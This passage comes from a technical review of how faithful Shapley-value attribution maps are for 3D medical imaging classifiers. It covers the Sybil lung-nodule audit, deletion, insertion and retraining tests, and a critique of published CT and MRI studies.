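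A good fit also wouldn't show that Sybil treats nodules as units independent of the background, which is another of the paper's conclusions. Every coalition for a patient has the same background, and the values are fitted separately for each patient, so the calculation can't show whether the same nodule would have the same effect in someone else's lungs.

### What the nodule values showed

To summarise each scan, Sobieski and colleagues calculate the share of the predicted risk that disappears when all the nodules are removed. If the predicted risk is 20% with the nodules and 8% without them, the share is 60%.

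In most LUNA25 scans with benign nodules, the nodules' share of the risk was low, as it should be. Scans with confirmed cancer fell into two groups, one with a share near zero. Sobieski and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Sybil's predictions often depend on the background rather than on known cancers. That is plausible, but a spherical mask that leaves part of a tumour in place would have the same effect. In iLDCT, nodules generally accounted for more of the risk, including in more of the benign cases.

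In one false positive, nodules accounted for 60% of the risk Sybil predicted. Almost all of that came from one large, dense nodule among five, which a radiologist might well have worried about too. In another false positive, nodules accounted for 78%, mostly because of one with a dense centre surrounded by a hazy area, which can indicate either cancer or pneumonia. On that patient's follow-up scans, Sybil's score depended mainly on a different nodule, and the researchers consider this inconsistency a reason not to trust it.

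Sybil gave one malignant case a low risk score, and the patient's two nodules accounted for only 11% of that risk. Both nodules lay just beneath the pleura, the membrane around the lung. Sybil also gave almost no weight to a malignant nodule at the pleura on another patient's successive yearly scans.

#### Malignant nodules with negative values

In another patient with cancer, Sybil correctly predicted a high risk, but the malignant nodules had negative values. A positive interaction between the nodules cancelled out these values, so the nodules' total contribution was about zero and the high score came from the background. Sobieski and colleagues say that Sybil treated the nodules as evidence against cancer.

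The interaction makes that reading doubtful. If the scan has two nodules, as the description suggests, each nodule's second-order value is its effect when the other is absent. Suppose each one alone lowers the logit by 0.5 and the interaction is +1:

| Nodules left intact | Change from the nodule-free scan |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Either one | −0.5 |
| Both | 0 |

Removing either nodule from the patient's actual scan would lower the score by 0.5, so each one counts in favour of cancer when the other is present. The ordinary Shapley values are both zero, as they were for the hippocampi, so a standard map would have shown nothing for either nodule. The researchers' main point still holds, because removing both nodules barely changes the prediction, and a clinician would expect malignant nodules to matter.

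#### ECG electrodes and other objects

The researchers also checked whether Sybil relied on anything other than nodules. They used its attention map to define a set of regions, filled those regions with the diffusion network, and computed the same kind of values.

In one benign scan, two symmetrically placed ECG electrodes on the patient's chest together accounted for 50% of the predicted risk, so replacing both regions would halve it. In other scans, Sybil's score depended on what looked like the metal snaps of a hospital gown, on a metal object behind the patient's back and on an enlarged thyroid. A cross-section of one patient's chin lowered the score.

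Sobieski and colleagues suggest that Sybil associates electrodes with critical illness. The experiment shows that the electrodes raised the score in this patient, but not why or how often this happens. Adding electrodes to scans that have none would test both. Choosing regions by attention may also miss some shortcuts, because Sybil has a second branch that doesn't use attention. The control experiment with random regions found little outside the attention map, but it covered only the lungs, where there are no electrodes.

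### Inserting nodules

The audit's other method adds a nodule instead of removing one. The researchers copy a nodule from another patient, paste it into the scan, add noise, and use the diffusion network to remove the noise, which blends the nodule into its surroundings. Too little noise leaves visible edges, and too much changes the nodule. Radiologists compared 110 pairs of original and inserted nodules at eleven noise levels, and the best compromise was 30% of the full noising process.

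The result is Sybil's logit with the inserted nodule minus its logit without it. Because the method compares just two scans, the result is easy to interpret as the effect of adding this nodule at this place in an otherwise unchanged scan. Unlike Shapley methods, it doesn't average over coalitions or divide the score among regions.

The researchers inserted the same malignant nodule at more than 5,000 places in one patient's scan. Sybil responded strongly at the base of the lung, more weakly at a point near the pleura, and not at all at a third point. These differences suggest that Sybil's response to a nodule depends on its surroundings.

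They then inserted each of 20 nodules at about 900 places in each of 12 patients' scans, roughly 200,000 insertions in total. Nodules in the upper lobes raised the score more than those in the middle and lower lobes, but there was no difference between the left and right lungs. The upper-lobe effect agrees with established clinical risk models, in which a nodule in an upper lobe is more likely to be cancer. The pattern was similar in all the patients.

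A nodule's effect also fell as it was placed closer to the pleura. Distance from the pleura explained only 7% of the variation by itself and 46% in a model that let the trend differ between nodules, but part of that increase may reflect some nodules having larger effects everywhere. Malignant nodules lost much of their effect near the edge, while benign ones kept theirs. The insertions used only 20 nodules and 12 patients, so the very small p-values overstate the certainty. But Sybil also gave little weight to real cancers beneath the pleura in the removal experiments, and the agreement between two different methods makes the weakness more credible. This weakness matters because adenocarcinoma, the most common type of lung cancer, usually starts in the outer part of the lung.

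Sobieski and colleagues suspect that zero-padding is responsible. Convolutional networks add zeros around the edge of the image so that their filters can process the outermost voxels, and these zeros can weaken the filters' responses near the edge. But the chest wall usually separates the edge of the lung from the edge of the image, so the padding would have to act across that gap. Padding also doesn't readily explain why benign nodules were unaffected. Repeating the insertions with a wide margin of air added around the scan would test the explanation, because the lung edge would then be much further from the padding.

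## Testing whether a map is faithful

Researchers test maps indirectly because they have no correct map for a trained classifier to compare them with. They change the scan, the classifier or the map, and check whether the result is what they would expect if the map were faithful.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the regions from the highest attribution to the lowest.
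2. Fill the top region, run the classifier and record the score of the class that the map explains.
3. Fill the next region too, and continue until nothing of the original scan remains.
4. Repeat with the order reversed, and with random orders for comparison.

An insertion test starts with every region of the scan replaced, then restores the regions in order from highest-ranked to lowest. The score rises quickly if the map is good.

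The usual summary of a deletion curve is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). *Normalized AOPC* (2024) defines it as the average drop in score over all the steps, which in the notation used so far is

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\big[v(N) - v(N \setminus T_k)\big]$$

Here $M$ is the number of regions and $T_k$ is the set of the first $k$ regions removed. Some papers instead report the area under the curve, for which lower is better. The area between the perturbation curves (ABPC), which *DocXEval* (2026) also uses, is the AOPC for the highest-first order minus the AOPC for the lowest-first order.

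In the invented chest CT, nodules A and B have Shapley values of 1.5 each, and scar C has a value of −1. If the analyst adds a patch of air outside the body, D, its value is 0 because it never affects the score.

| Regions removed | Score, highest first (A, B, D, C) | Score, lowest first (C, D, B, A) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| One | 1 | 3 |
| Two | −1 | 3 |
| Three | −1 | 2 |
| All four | 0 | 0 |
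| **AOPC** | **2.25** | **0** |

The four drops in the highest-first column are 1, 3, 3 and 2, which average 2.25. The ABPC is 2.25 − 0 = 2.25. Random orders have an average AOPC of 1.04 and an average ABPC of zero.

A raw AOPC is hard to compare between patients, because a scan whose score starts far above its base score has further to fall. One remedy is to divide by the total fall, $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. Another is to locate the result between the lowest and highest AOPC that any order could achieve on that scan:

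$$\mathrm{NAOPC} = \frac{\mathrm{AOPC} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\max} - \mathrm{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

In the example, the limits are 0 and 2.25, so the map's normalised AOPC is 1 and random orders average 0.46. Subtracting the normalised AOPC of the reversed order from the map's gives a normalised ABPC between −1 and 1. The analyst can find both limits from the 512 coalition scores when there are nine organs, but needs an approximate search when there are hundreds of supervoxels.

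Deletion and insertion tests can rank the same two maps in opposite order. Suppose a classifier's score is 1 if either of two lesions, P and Q, is visible, plus 0.5 if an enlarged lymph node, R, is visible. Removing R from the intact scan lowers the score from 1.5 to 1, while removing P leaves it unchanged, so a map that ranks R first looks better after one deletion. If all three start hidden, revealing P raises the score to 1 and revealing R raises it only to 0.5, so a map that ranks P first looks better after one insertion. The Shapley values of P, Q and R are all 0.5.

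*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible between any two of three common criteria. Two of the criteria correspond to deleting the top regions and to keeping only those regions. The third, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the score change predicted from the attributions and the actual change. Infidelity can detect attributions of the wrong size, whereas deletion tests use only the order of the regions. Even exact Shapley values have some infidelity when regions interact, as the two nodules do.

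### Ranking by signed or absolute value

The table above ranks regions by signed value, so it tests whether A and B raise the score and C lowers it. Ranking by absolute value tests whether A, B and C affect the score more than D does, in either direction.

The absolute order is A, B, C, D. Its AOPC is 2.0 instead of 2.25, because the third removal, the scar, raises the score from −1 to 0. This doesn't make the absolute ranking worse, because a drop in score is the wrong measure for it. A fairer test removes the least influential regions first and records how far the score moves from its original value, up or down. In the order D, C, B, A, the score moves by 0.75 on average, compared with 1.0 in the signed order C, D, B, A.

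Some published tests rank regions by the magnitude of their attribution and others by its signed value, so results from the two kinds of test aren't comparable. *MambaLIFT* (2026) removes the pixels with the largest magnitudes first, whereas Brioso and colleagues ranked their supervoxels by signed value. Grad-CAM maps also have no negative values, so a signed test can't show whether Grad-CAM would have ranked the scar below the air.

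### Four fills on breast MRI

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted parts of the image. They used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and kept 116 for testing. Their classifier was a slice transformer, which encodes each slice separately and then combines the slices into one prediction.

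The comparison covered seven ways of making a map. Last-layer Attention and Attention Rollout use only the transformer's attention weights, which control how much each image patch draws on the others, and they give the same map for every class. Grad-SAM, Gradient Attention Rollout, GMAR, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM also use gradients, so their maps are specific to a class.

The researchers removed patches in steps of 5%, using four strategies. Three replaced the patches with black, white or the scan's minimum intensity. After z-scoring, they set black to −10 and white to +10, both outside the range of any test scan. The fourth strategy was attention masking, which drops the patches from the transformer's computation. The table shows the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

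| Fill | Random order | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM | Grad-SAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 | 0.347 | 0.352 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.342 | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.383 |
| Minimum intensity | 0.476 | 0.327 | 0.323 | 0.377 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.412 | 0.417 |

The table omits GMAR because the paper gives two different attention-masking scores for it, 0.412 and 0.445.

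With black masking, the best map beat a random order by only 0.009, and their confidence intervals overlapped. With attention masking, the gap was 0.176. The random order scored 0.355 under black masking, close to the one third that a three-class model would average if its output no longer depended on the image. The black patches apparently disrupted the classifier so quickly that their order hardly mattered.

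Poolpol and colleagues conclude that maps perform much like random orders under fixed-intensity fills. This holds for the black fill but not for the white one, where Grad-CAM beat the random order by 0.077 and the intervals were well apart. They also stress that the ranking of methods changes with the fill. The two leading methods did swap places, but their scores differed by at most 0.010 and the intervals overlapped, so the swap could be due to chance.

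Comparing class-specific maps with class-agnostic ones also unfairly favored the class-specific maps. When the researchers averaged the Grad-CAM maps over the three classes, the score under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than Last-layer Attention's 0.407. A Shapley map explains one class, so it has the same advantage over an attention map.

None of the seven methods uses Shapley values, so the study doesn't show how well Shapley maps would do. The classifier was right only 57% of the time and found 53% of the malignant cases. Faithfulness can still be tested on an inaccurate classifier, but the methods could rank differently on a better one.

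The finding about fills also applies to Shapley maps. A deletion test uses only the order of the patches, so black masking would have hidden the merits of a Shapley map on this classifier too. Attention masking is not necessarily the right alternative, because it performed poorly on brain MRI in Sridhar and colleagues' tests.

### Testing a map with its own baseline

Each score in a deletion curve is the classifier's score for one coalition. An analyst who has computed exact Shapley values for nine organs has already run all 512 coalitions, so a deletion test with the same fill needs no new runs and gives no new information about the classifier. If the Shapley values are estimates, the test can reveal errors in them, but it can't reveal a bad fill.

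For example, a tumour of average brightness in a z-scored MRI gets little attribution when hidden pixels are replaced with zero, because zero is the average brightness. If the deletion test also fills with zeros, deleting the tumour doesn't lower the classifier's score, which appears to confirm that the tumour was unimportant.

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) measured the advantage of a matching fill on photographs. They made Shapley maps with four fills and tested each map with all four, on two measures. The matching fill scored best in six of the eight comparisons and fell short by less than 0.002 in the other two. The advantage was moderate. In one test, the ABPC was 0.47 with the matching fill and 0.40 with the worst mismatch. Even that mismatch scored better than every other type of map.

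Testing with a different fill avoids the circularity, but the test then makes a different comparison from the map. In the emphysema example, a healthy-lung baseline gives the diseased region +1 and the three healthy regions 0. If the deletion test fills with air, replacing the diseased region leaves the score at 1, and replacing the healthy regions then raises it to 4. The score never falls, so the map fails the test even though it correctly shows how the patient differs from someone with healthy lungs.

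The choice of fill also lets researchers favour a method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), gradient times input ranked first with a mean fill, but SHAP ranked first with random colours. Blücher and colleagues ranked a set of standard methods under 40 combinations of fill, patch size and network. Removing the most important patches first produced 17 different rankings, and removing the least important first produced 23. The ABPC produced only seven, which differed mainly in the order of the weaker methods.

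The ABPC is steadier because it doesn't depend on how fast random removal lowers the score. If random removal brings the score close to its minimum, as black masking did on breast MRI, even a perfect highest-first order can do little better. But a stable ranking can still be wrong if all the fills share a fault.

A reasonable compromise is to choose the main fill before seeing results and then repeat the test with a different one, as *MambaLIFT* did with mean colour and then blur. Some methods also need another kind of test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises maps directly for the area under the insertion and deletion curves, so a high score on those curves is not independent evidence that the maps are faithful.

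### Randomising the classifier's weights

Replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers destroys everything it learned, so a map that hardly changes afterwards can't have been showing what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) randomised the layers one after another from the output down and compared the maps at each stage. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, which keeps only positive gradient signals, produced nearly the same map throughout, and it looked much like the output of an edge detector.

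When a test randomizes a model's weights, it must compare the signed values of the maps from before and after. Integrated Gradients maps still looked like the original after several layers were randomized, and the ranking by absolute value stayed similar, but the correlation between signed values fell to about zero almost immediately. Shapley maps that use anatomical regions also need a signed comparison, because the organ outlines stay in place whatever the weights are.

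Adebayo and colleagues also retrained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised the labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new images. A map that stays the same after this retraining can't be explaining how the images relate to the diagnosis.

These tests are easy to pass. Teneggi and colleagues found that all the methods they compared passed full randomisation on synthetic images, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepSHAP maps also changed. A method that samples coalitions will almost always pass, because it computes its values from the classifier's scores. A learned explainer is an exception. Once trained, it no longer runs the classifier, so its map stays the same even if the hospital replaces the classifier. A method can also fail because of the task used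 in the test rather than a flaw in the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed.

### Retraining after removal

The score may drop after deletion because the image has lost information or because of missingness bias. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separate the two by retraining. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), overwrites the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy suggests a more faithful map.

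"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" shows why retraining matters when a map is tested by removing pixels. When a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph were replaced, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but networks retrained on the altered images reached 63.5%. Most of the drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network, since they still held enough information for most to be classified correctly. In tests with retraining, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation identified important pixels no better than random rankings did.

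Critics have found several problems with ROAR:

- *It tests a different network.* Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. If the original ignores a feature that the new network can use, accuracy stays high and a correct map looks bad.
- *The shape of the removed area can give away the answer.* Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of deciding whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map removes the object, but the retrained network can read the answer from the position of the hole. Their alternative, ROAD, fills holes with noisy values based on the neighbouring pixels, which makes the holes hard to detect, and skips retraining.
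- *Negative evidence stays in the image.* Removing the highest signed values first leaves the regions with negative values, which can still help a new network identify the class. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, keep the top-ranked pixels instead and retrain on those. Integrated Gradients then did best in their small experiments, as they expected from theory. But they treat this agreement as support for the new test, which assumes that the theory predicts the best map.
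- *Blurring a map improves its score.* Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed existing maps without consulting the classifier, which can't add information about it. Smoothing still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78.

When a map is tested by removing the pixels it highlights, Shapley maps with large regions have an advantage over voxel-level gradient maps that has nothing to do with the classifier. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random and retrained the classifier. Accuracy was 71% when the removed half was scattered pixels and 28% when it was one rectangle. A fair random control therefore has to use the same regions as the map.

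Testing faithfulness by retraining is rarely practical for 3D Shapley maps. At an hour per map, computing maps for 1,000 training scans would take 1,000 hours before the first new network could start training.

### Planting a signal with a known answer

An analyst can also create a case where the correct answer is known. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduced a dataset of synthetic birds whose parts can be removed one at a time without leaving a hole in the image. An analyst can then compare a map with the effect of removing a beak or a wing on the classifier's output.

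An analyst can stamp a small bright square into a corner of most training scans with tumours and few of those without, then train a classifier on them. To check that the classifier uses the square, the analyst removes it from some test scans and confirms that the score drops. If it does, a faithful map should rank the square's region near the top. This test catches regions that are too coarse, fills that resemble the square and methods that favour anatomy. But success with a bright square doesn't show that the method would detect a shortcut spread over the whole scan, such as a scanner's noise texture.

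A simpler test replaces the classifier with a formula, such as the mean intensity of one chosen region. The analyst can work out the exact Shapley values by hand, so this test quickly exposes coding mistakes.

### Control regions and overlap with lesions

Filling any part of the scan may change the score, so the effect of filling one region should be compared with the effect of filling another of the same size, in similar tissue away from the lesion. Overlap scores need controls too, because a blob placed in the middle of every chest radiograph will cover some lesions by chance.

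Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, used such controls to audit vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about an image. On 637 chest radiographs, they measured how much one model's attention covered the boxes radiologists had drawn around findings. Coverage was 0.037 for the true boxes, 0.042 for shifted copies, 0.048 for boxes of random size and 0.052 for boxes placed far away. The attention map therefore marked the findings no better than it marked arbitrary areas.

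Researchers hid each of an image's 256 patches in turn and compared the effect on the model's answer with the attention map. The correlation was slightly negative for most models. One model had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so the image had almost no effect for a map to explain.

Overlap with a lesion isn't evidence of faithfulness, because it is measured without testing the classifier's behaviour. Fine-tuning one model moved its attention map towards the lesions without bringing it closer to what drove the model's answers. The share of images where its attention peaked inside the radiologist's outline rose from 7% to 43%. On another dataset, the correlation between its attention and the effect of hiding patches went from −0.098 to −0.168. When the researchers ignored the direction of the effects, the correlation hardly changed,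 from −0.263 to −0.253.

Hiding a lesion can help show whether a model uses it. For a model specialised in chest radiographs, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared hiding the box a radiologist had drawn around the lesion with hiding a random area of the same size. On one dataset, hiding the box had a much larger effect on the model's decision margin, by 0.568. On another, the difference was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. A map that highlighted the boxes in the second dataset would have looked right to a radiologist but probably misrepresented what the model used.

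### Repeating the map

The analyst can repeat the estimate with new seeds, and can also compare the maps from two scans of the same patient, taken a short time apart, to see how sensitive the map is to noise and positioning. The regions have to match between scans, which is easier with organs than with supervoxels.

Theory only loosely limits how much a Shapley value can change when the scan changes. Lin and colleagues consider classifiers whose score changes by at most $L$ times the change in the scan. They prove that with a fixed or marginal baseline, the same limit holds for the score of every coalition. A Shapley value averages differences between two coalition scores, so it can change by at most $2L$ times the change in the scan. For a deep network $L$ may be very large, so the analyst has to measure directly how much the Shapley values change.

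If the classifier's score changes between the two scans, the map should change too. If the score stays the same but the regions with the highest attributions change, the map is too unstable to explain an individual patient's result. Stability alone is weak evidence that a map is faithful, because an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier, also gives nearly the same map each time.

### A protocol

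The early steps need the least computation or catch the most basic faults. The analyst should choose the fills, the ranking and the control regions before looking at any results.

1. **Run the method on a formula with known Shapley values.** Stop if the answers are wrong, because the code is faulty.
2. **Repeat the map with new seeds.** Stop if the leading regions change order or sign.
3. **Randomise the classifier's weights and recompute the map.** Stop if the signed values still rank the regions in much the same way.
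4. **Remove regions in random order on a few dozen scans.** Stop if the score collapses after the first few, whichever they are, and choose another fill or larger regions.
5. **Run deletion and insertion tests with the main fill, against 99 random orders of the same regions.** Stop if the map fails to beat at least 95 of them on either test.
6. **Repeat step 5 with a second fill that suits the same clinical question.** Stop if the map's advantage disappears, because the first result may have been circular.
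7. **Replace the top region, then matched control regions, in the intact scan.** Stop if the controls change the score just as much. If the top region has no effect, check first whether another region carries the same evidence.
8. **Plant a signal in a retrained copy of the classifier, if the map is meant to detect shortcuts.** Stop if the copy relies on the signal and the map misses it.
9. **Compare maps from repeat scans, if any exist.** Stop using the map for individual patients if the score is stable but the leading regions are not.

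## How Shapley maps of scans have performed in tests

Very few researchers have run any of these tests on Shapley maps of 3D scans. Bhati and colleagues searched PubMed, IEEE Xplore and three other sources for studies from January 2018 to May 2026 that applied attribution methods to volumetric scans. They found 1,330 records, read 175 reports in full and kept 32 studies. Only four of the 32 measured the quality of their maps. Most of the rest judged the maps by eye or against known anatomy, or did not evaluate them separately.

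The review's table of methods lists two Shapley studies, the Sybil audit and a study of breast density. Both appear under SHAP, and the Sybil audit also appears under "generative Shapley". Neither is among the four studies that measured map quality. Chrabaszcz and colleagues are among the four and tested KernelSHAP, but the review doesn't count theirs as a SHAP study. It also lists their metric as AOPC, when they used a correlation.

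The counts are therefore approximate. Bhati and colleagues also did not keep their complete search strings or a record of why they excluded each report, so nobody can repeat the search exactly. They did not rate the quality of the studies, and they excluded 74 reports for having no 3D model, which removed most work on single slices. Their table omits at least four studies that seem to meet their criteria, two of which applied SHAP to 3D classifiers of brain MRI. More than half of the 32 studies used MRI, mostly of the brain, so even the general pattern may not hold for CT.

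### KernelSHAP against gradient maps

Chrabaszcz and colleagues' benchmark on a chest CT segmentation model is the most detailed comparison of Shapley and gradient maps on 3D scans. They tested the two versions of KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the scan. They also measured how much each map changed when they added slight noise to the scan. The scores are averages over seven of the model's 17 labels.

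| Method | Faithfulness, public scans | Faithfulness, private scans | Change under noise, public | Change under noise, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, cubes | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| KernelSHAP, anatomical regions | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Plain gradient | 0.38 | 0.41 | 1.13 | 1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

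KernelSHAP has the worst scores for faithfulness (higher is better) and the best scores for change under noise (lower is better).

The faithfulness test suits gradient maps much better than region maps, because it removes scattered voxels. Each of its 100 rounds sets 50,176 random voxels to zero. If a region fills a tenth of the scan, each round zeroes about 5,018 of its voxels, and that number typically varies by only 67. The rounds therefore differ mainly in which voxels they zero within each region, and a map with one value per region can't reflect that.

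The low correlations show that KernelSHAP's maps poorly predict the effect of scattered specks of air (the fill value, zero, corresponds to −1024 HU after the study's rescaling, which is close to air). The correlations don't show whether removing the whole heart would change the score by the amount its Shapley value suggests. When Brioso and colleagues removed whole regions from whole-body CT, their KernelSHAP maps separated influential regions from unimportant ones. However, their study compared ways of dividing the scan, not attribution methods.

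The KernelSHAP estimates may also have been poor. Chrabaszcz and colleagues used 200 coalitions for the 17 anatomical regions, out of 131,072 possible ones. For the cubes they used 1,000 coalitions, but they report about 64 cubes in one place and 512 in another. With 512 cubes, they would have had only about two coalitions per estimated value. They also used a penalised regression, which makes the estimates less variable but biases them.

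That weakens the good stability result. Slight noise also hardly changes the effect of removing an entire lung, so large regions would tend to give stable maps regardless. KernelSHAP is so slow that the researchers used only three noisy copies per map, and the whole benchmark still took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe KernelSHAP as unfaithful and chose SmoothGrad for the rest of their work. The choice was sensible because they needed a value for every voxel, but it is not good evidence against computing Shapley values for organs. None of this work concerns a classifier.

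### Comparisons on volumetric classifiers

Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026), in *XIME3D*, tested ten attribution methods on volumetric CT with five preprocessing variants, in more than 300 configurations. They checked whether each map depended on the model's input, internal structure and output. Integrated Gradients and a version of it that uses blurring gave the most consistent maps, while SmoothGrad and a related method, VarGrad, responded less to changes in the model.

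Those four methods all use gradients, so the finding doesn't show how KernelSHAP or DeepSHAP would rank. Because it is an overall result, it also doesn't show whether the ranking changes between preprocessing variants. Such a change would matter for Shapley maps, because rescaling a CT scan can change what a fill value of zero represents.

The XIME3D result also conflicts with the chest CT benchmark, in which SmoothGrad beat Integrated Gradients on both faithfulness and stability. Both results could be right, because the two studies used different tasks and measures. But if the ranking of two gradient methods can reverse between studies, KernelSHAP's low ranking in one segmentation benchmark is weak evidence of how it would perform on a classifier.

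*An explainable three dimension framework to uncover learning patterns* (2023) measured the faithfulness of explanations for 3D networks that detect the paracingulate sulcus, a fold present in some brains and absent in others. The researchers extended SHAP and Grad-CAM to three dimensions and built a framework that combines them with statistical features of brain shape across the group. They report that it gave more faithful explanations than traditional methods. However, they were testing their own framework, and because the result concerns explanations for the whole group, it doesn't show whether SHAP gave a correct map for any one person.

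Highton, Chong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation (RISE) for 3D XAI*, noted a lack of published, systematically tested methods for explaining 3D medical classifiers. They adapted RISE, the random-mask method, to a network that detects bleeding in the brain on CT. RISE depends on masking as Shapley maps do, although it does not compute Shapley values. Combining several algorithms for generating the 3D masks gave better and more reliable maps, according to numerical measures and one clinical expert. This supports the precaution of repeating a Shapley map with a second way of dividing the scan.

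Teneggi and colleagues' study of head CT is still the closest to a direct comparison of Shapley values with other methods on a 3D classifier. Selecting slices by Shapley value worked about as well as using the network's own slice weights, and within a slice, Shapley values did not consistently outperform Grad-CAM.

### Keeping only the top patches

*SMILE* (Yang, Schmatz and colleagues, 2026) compares SHAP and LIME with a network of the same name, which selects a limited number of patches and bases its prediction on them. The test keeps only the patches that a map marks as important and measures how much confidence the model loses.

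Their larger imaging test used CT scans from 751 patients with COVID-19, 202 with severe symptoms and 549 with mild ones. They gave the network each 3D scan as a flat montage of 700 × 700 pixels, divided into patches of 70 × 70 pixels. The other test used optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show layers of the retina using light, from 100 people with or without glaucoma.

| Measure (lower is better) | LIME | SHAP | SMILE |
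|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence lost, COVID-19 CT (%) | 36.4 | 48.1 | 30.2 |
| Confidence lost, glaucoma OCT (%) | 12.0 | 15.1 | 9.2 |
| Largest change after a slight alteration, COVID-19 CT | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Largest change after a slight alteration, glaucoma OCT | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

SMILE did best on every measure, but Yang and colleagues ran the test themselves, and the scores don't all come from the same network. They applied SHAP and LIME to a second network, which had the same encoders as SMILE but lacked its built-in selection of patches. Only SMILE had been trained on partly hidden images, so hiding most of the scan could have disrupted the second network regardless of which patches remained. Any difference in the networks' starting confidence could also affect the comparison, because a more confident network has more room for its confidence to fall.

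SMILE's 30% loss is surprising because its prediction is supposed to depend only on the selected patches, so hiding the others should change little. Yang and colleagues don't explain the loss.

The comparison between SHAP and LIME is fairer because both explained the same network, whose confidence fell more with SHAP than with LIME on both datasets. But Yang and colleagues don't state which SHAP algorithm they used, how many coalitions they sampled or what they put in place of the hidden patches. Without the number of coalitions, a reader can't judge whether the SHAP values had converged. The paper also gives two different numbers of CT patches to keep, 30 and 60, and reports no result for random patches on this test.

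Even exact Shapley values could do badly here, because COVID-19 often affects several parts of both lungs. The highest-ranked patches may therefore carry much the same information, like the two sevens in the digit example. So the result is only weak evidence that SHAP's estimates of each patch's effect were wrong.

### Testing the model but not the map

Researchers who use Shapley maps in applied work often test the network carefully but only inspect the maps by eye. An early example is *Volumetric breast density estimation on MRI using explainable deep learning regression* (van der Velden, Janse and colleagues, 2020). Breast density, the percentage of the breast that consists of glandular and fibrous tissue, is a risk factor for cancer. The researchers trained a 3D network on MRI scans from 400 patients to estimate it directly. A Shapley explanation divides up the percentage the network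 outputs in the same way as it would a class score.

On 165 other patients, the estimates correlated at 0.81 with reference values from outlined tissue. The researchers then used DeepSHAP, with 15 random training scans as references, to give every voxel a value, which took about a second per scan.

Van der Velden and colleagues show the maps for four patients. In two accurate estimates, dense tissue had positive values and fat had negative ones, as they should. In two overestimates, positive values also appeared on the chest muscle and, in one patient, on part of the heart. The researchers conclude that the network relied on these structures when its estimates were wrong, and they suggest that a radiologist who distrusts an estimate could check the map.

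This is a plausible use, but four examples are too few to establish it. Breasts differ in shape, so where one patient has muscle, some reference scans may show fat or air. The positive values on the muscle may partly come from that mismatch.

A stronger test was possible because the researchers had already outlined the breast in every patient to calculate the reference densities. They could have measured what share of each map fell outside the breast and checked whether it was larger when the estimate was worse. They could also have replaced the muscle in the two scans with overestimated density and checked whether the estimates improved.

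#### Alzheimer's disease

Zahedipour, Saniee Abadeh and Shojaei (2026), in *Alzheimer’s disease prediction via an explainable CNN*, did follow their maps with a numerical test. They trained a 3D classifier on 140 brain MRI scans, half of them from people with Alzheimer's disease, and made a DeepSHAP map for each scan. Their procedure then had three steps:

1. Give each of 96 areas in a brain atlas a score based on its positive Shapley values, ignoring negative ones.
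2. Remove the lowest-scoring areas, which left 62 areas in one experiment and 50 in another.
3. Use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters candidate solutions, to search for a smaller set that still allows accurate classification.

The final list contains the 11 areas that both experiments selected. With masked scans, test accuracy was about 85% in the first experiment and 84% in the second. These accuracies come from the separate experiments, so they don't show how well the classifier would do with only the 11 shared areas.

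The test set was also small, at about 21 scans (15% of 140), so a single scan changes the accuracy by nearly five percentage points. More importantly, the study included no comparison with random sets of areas. Alzheimer's disease affects much of the brain, and a random half of the atlas might support similar accuracy. Zahedipour and colleagues observe that accuracy fell gradually as they removed more areas and infer that the remaining ones were important, but removing random areas could have the same effect.

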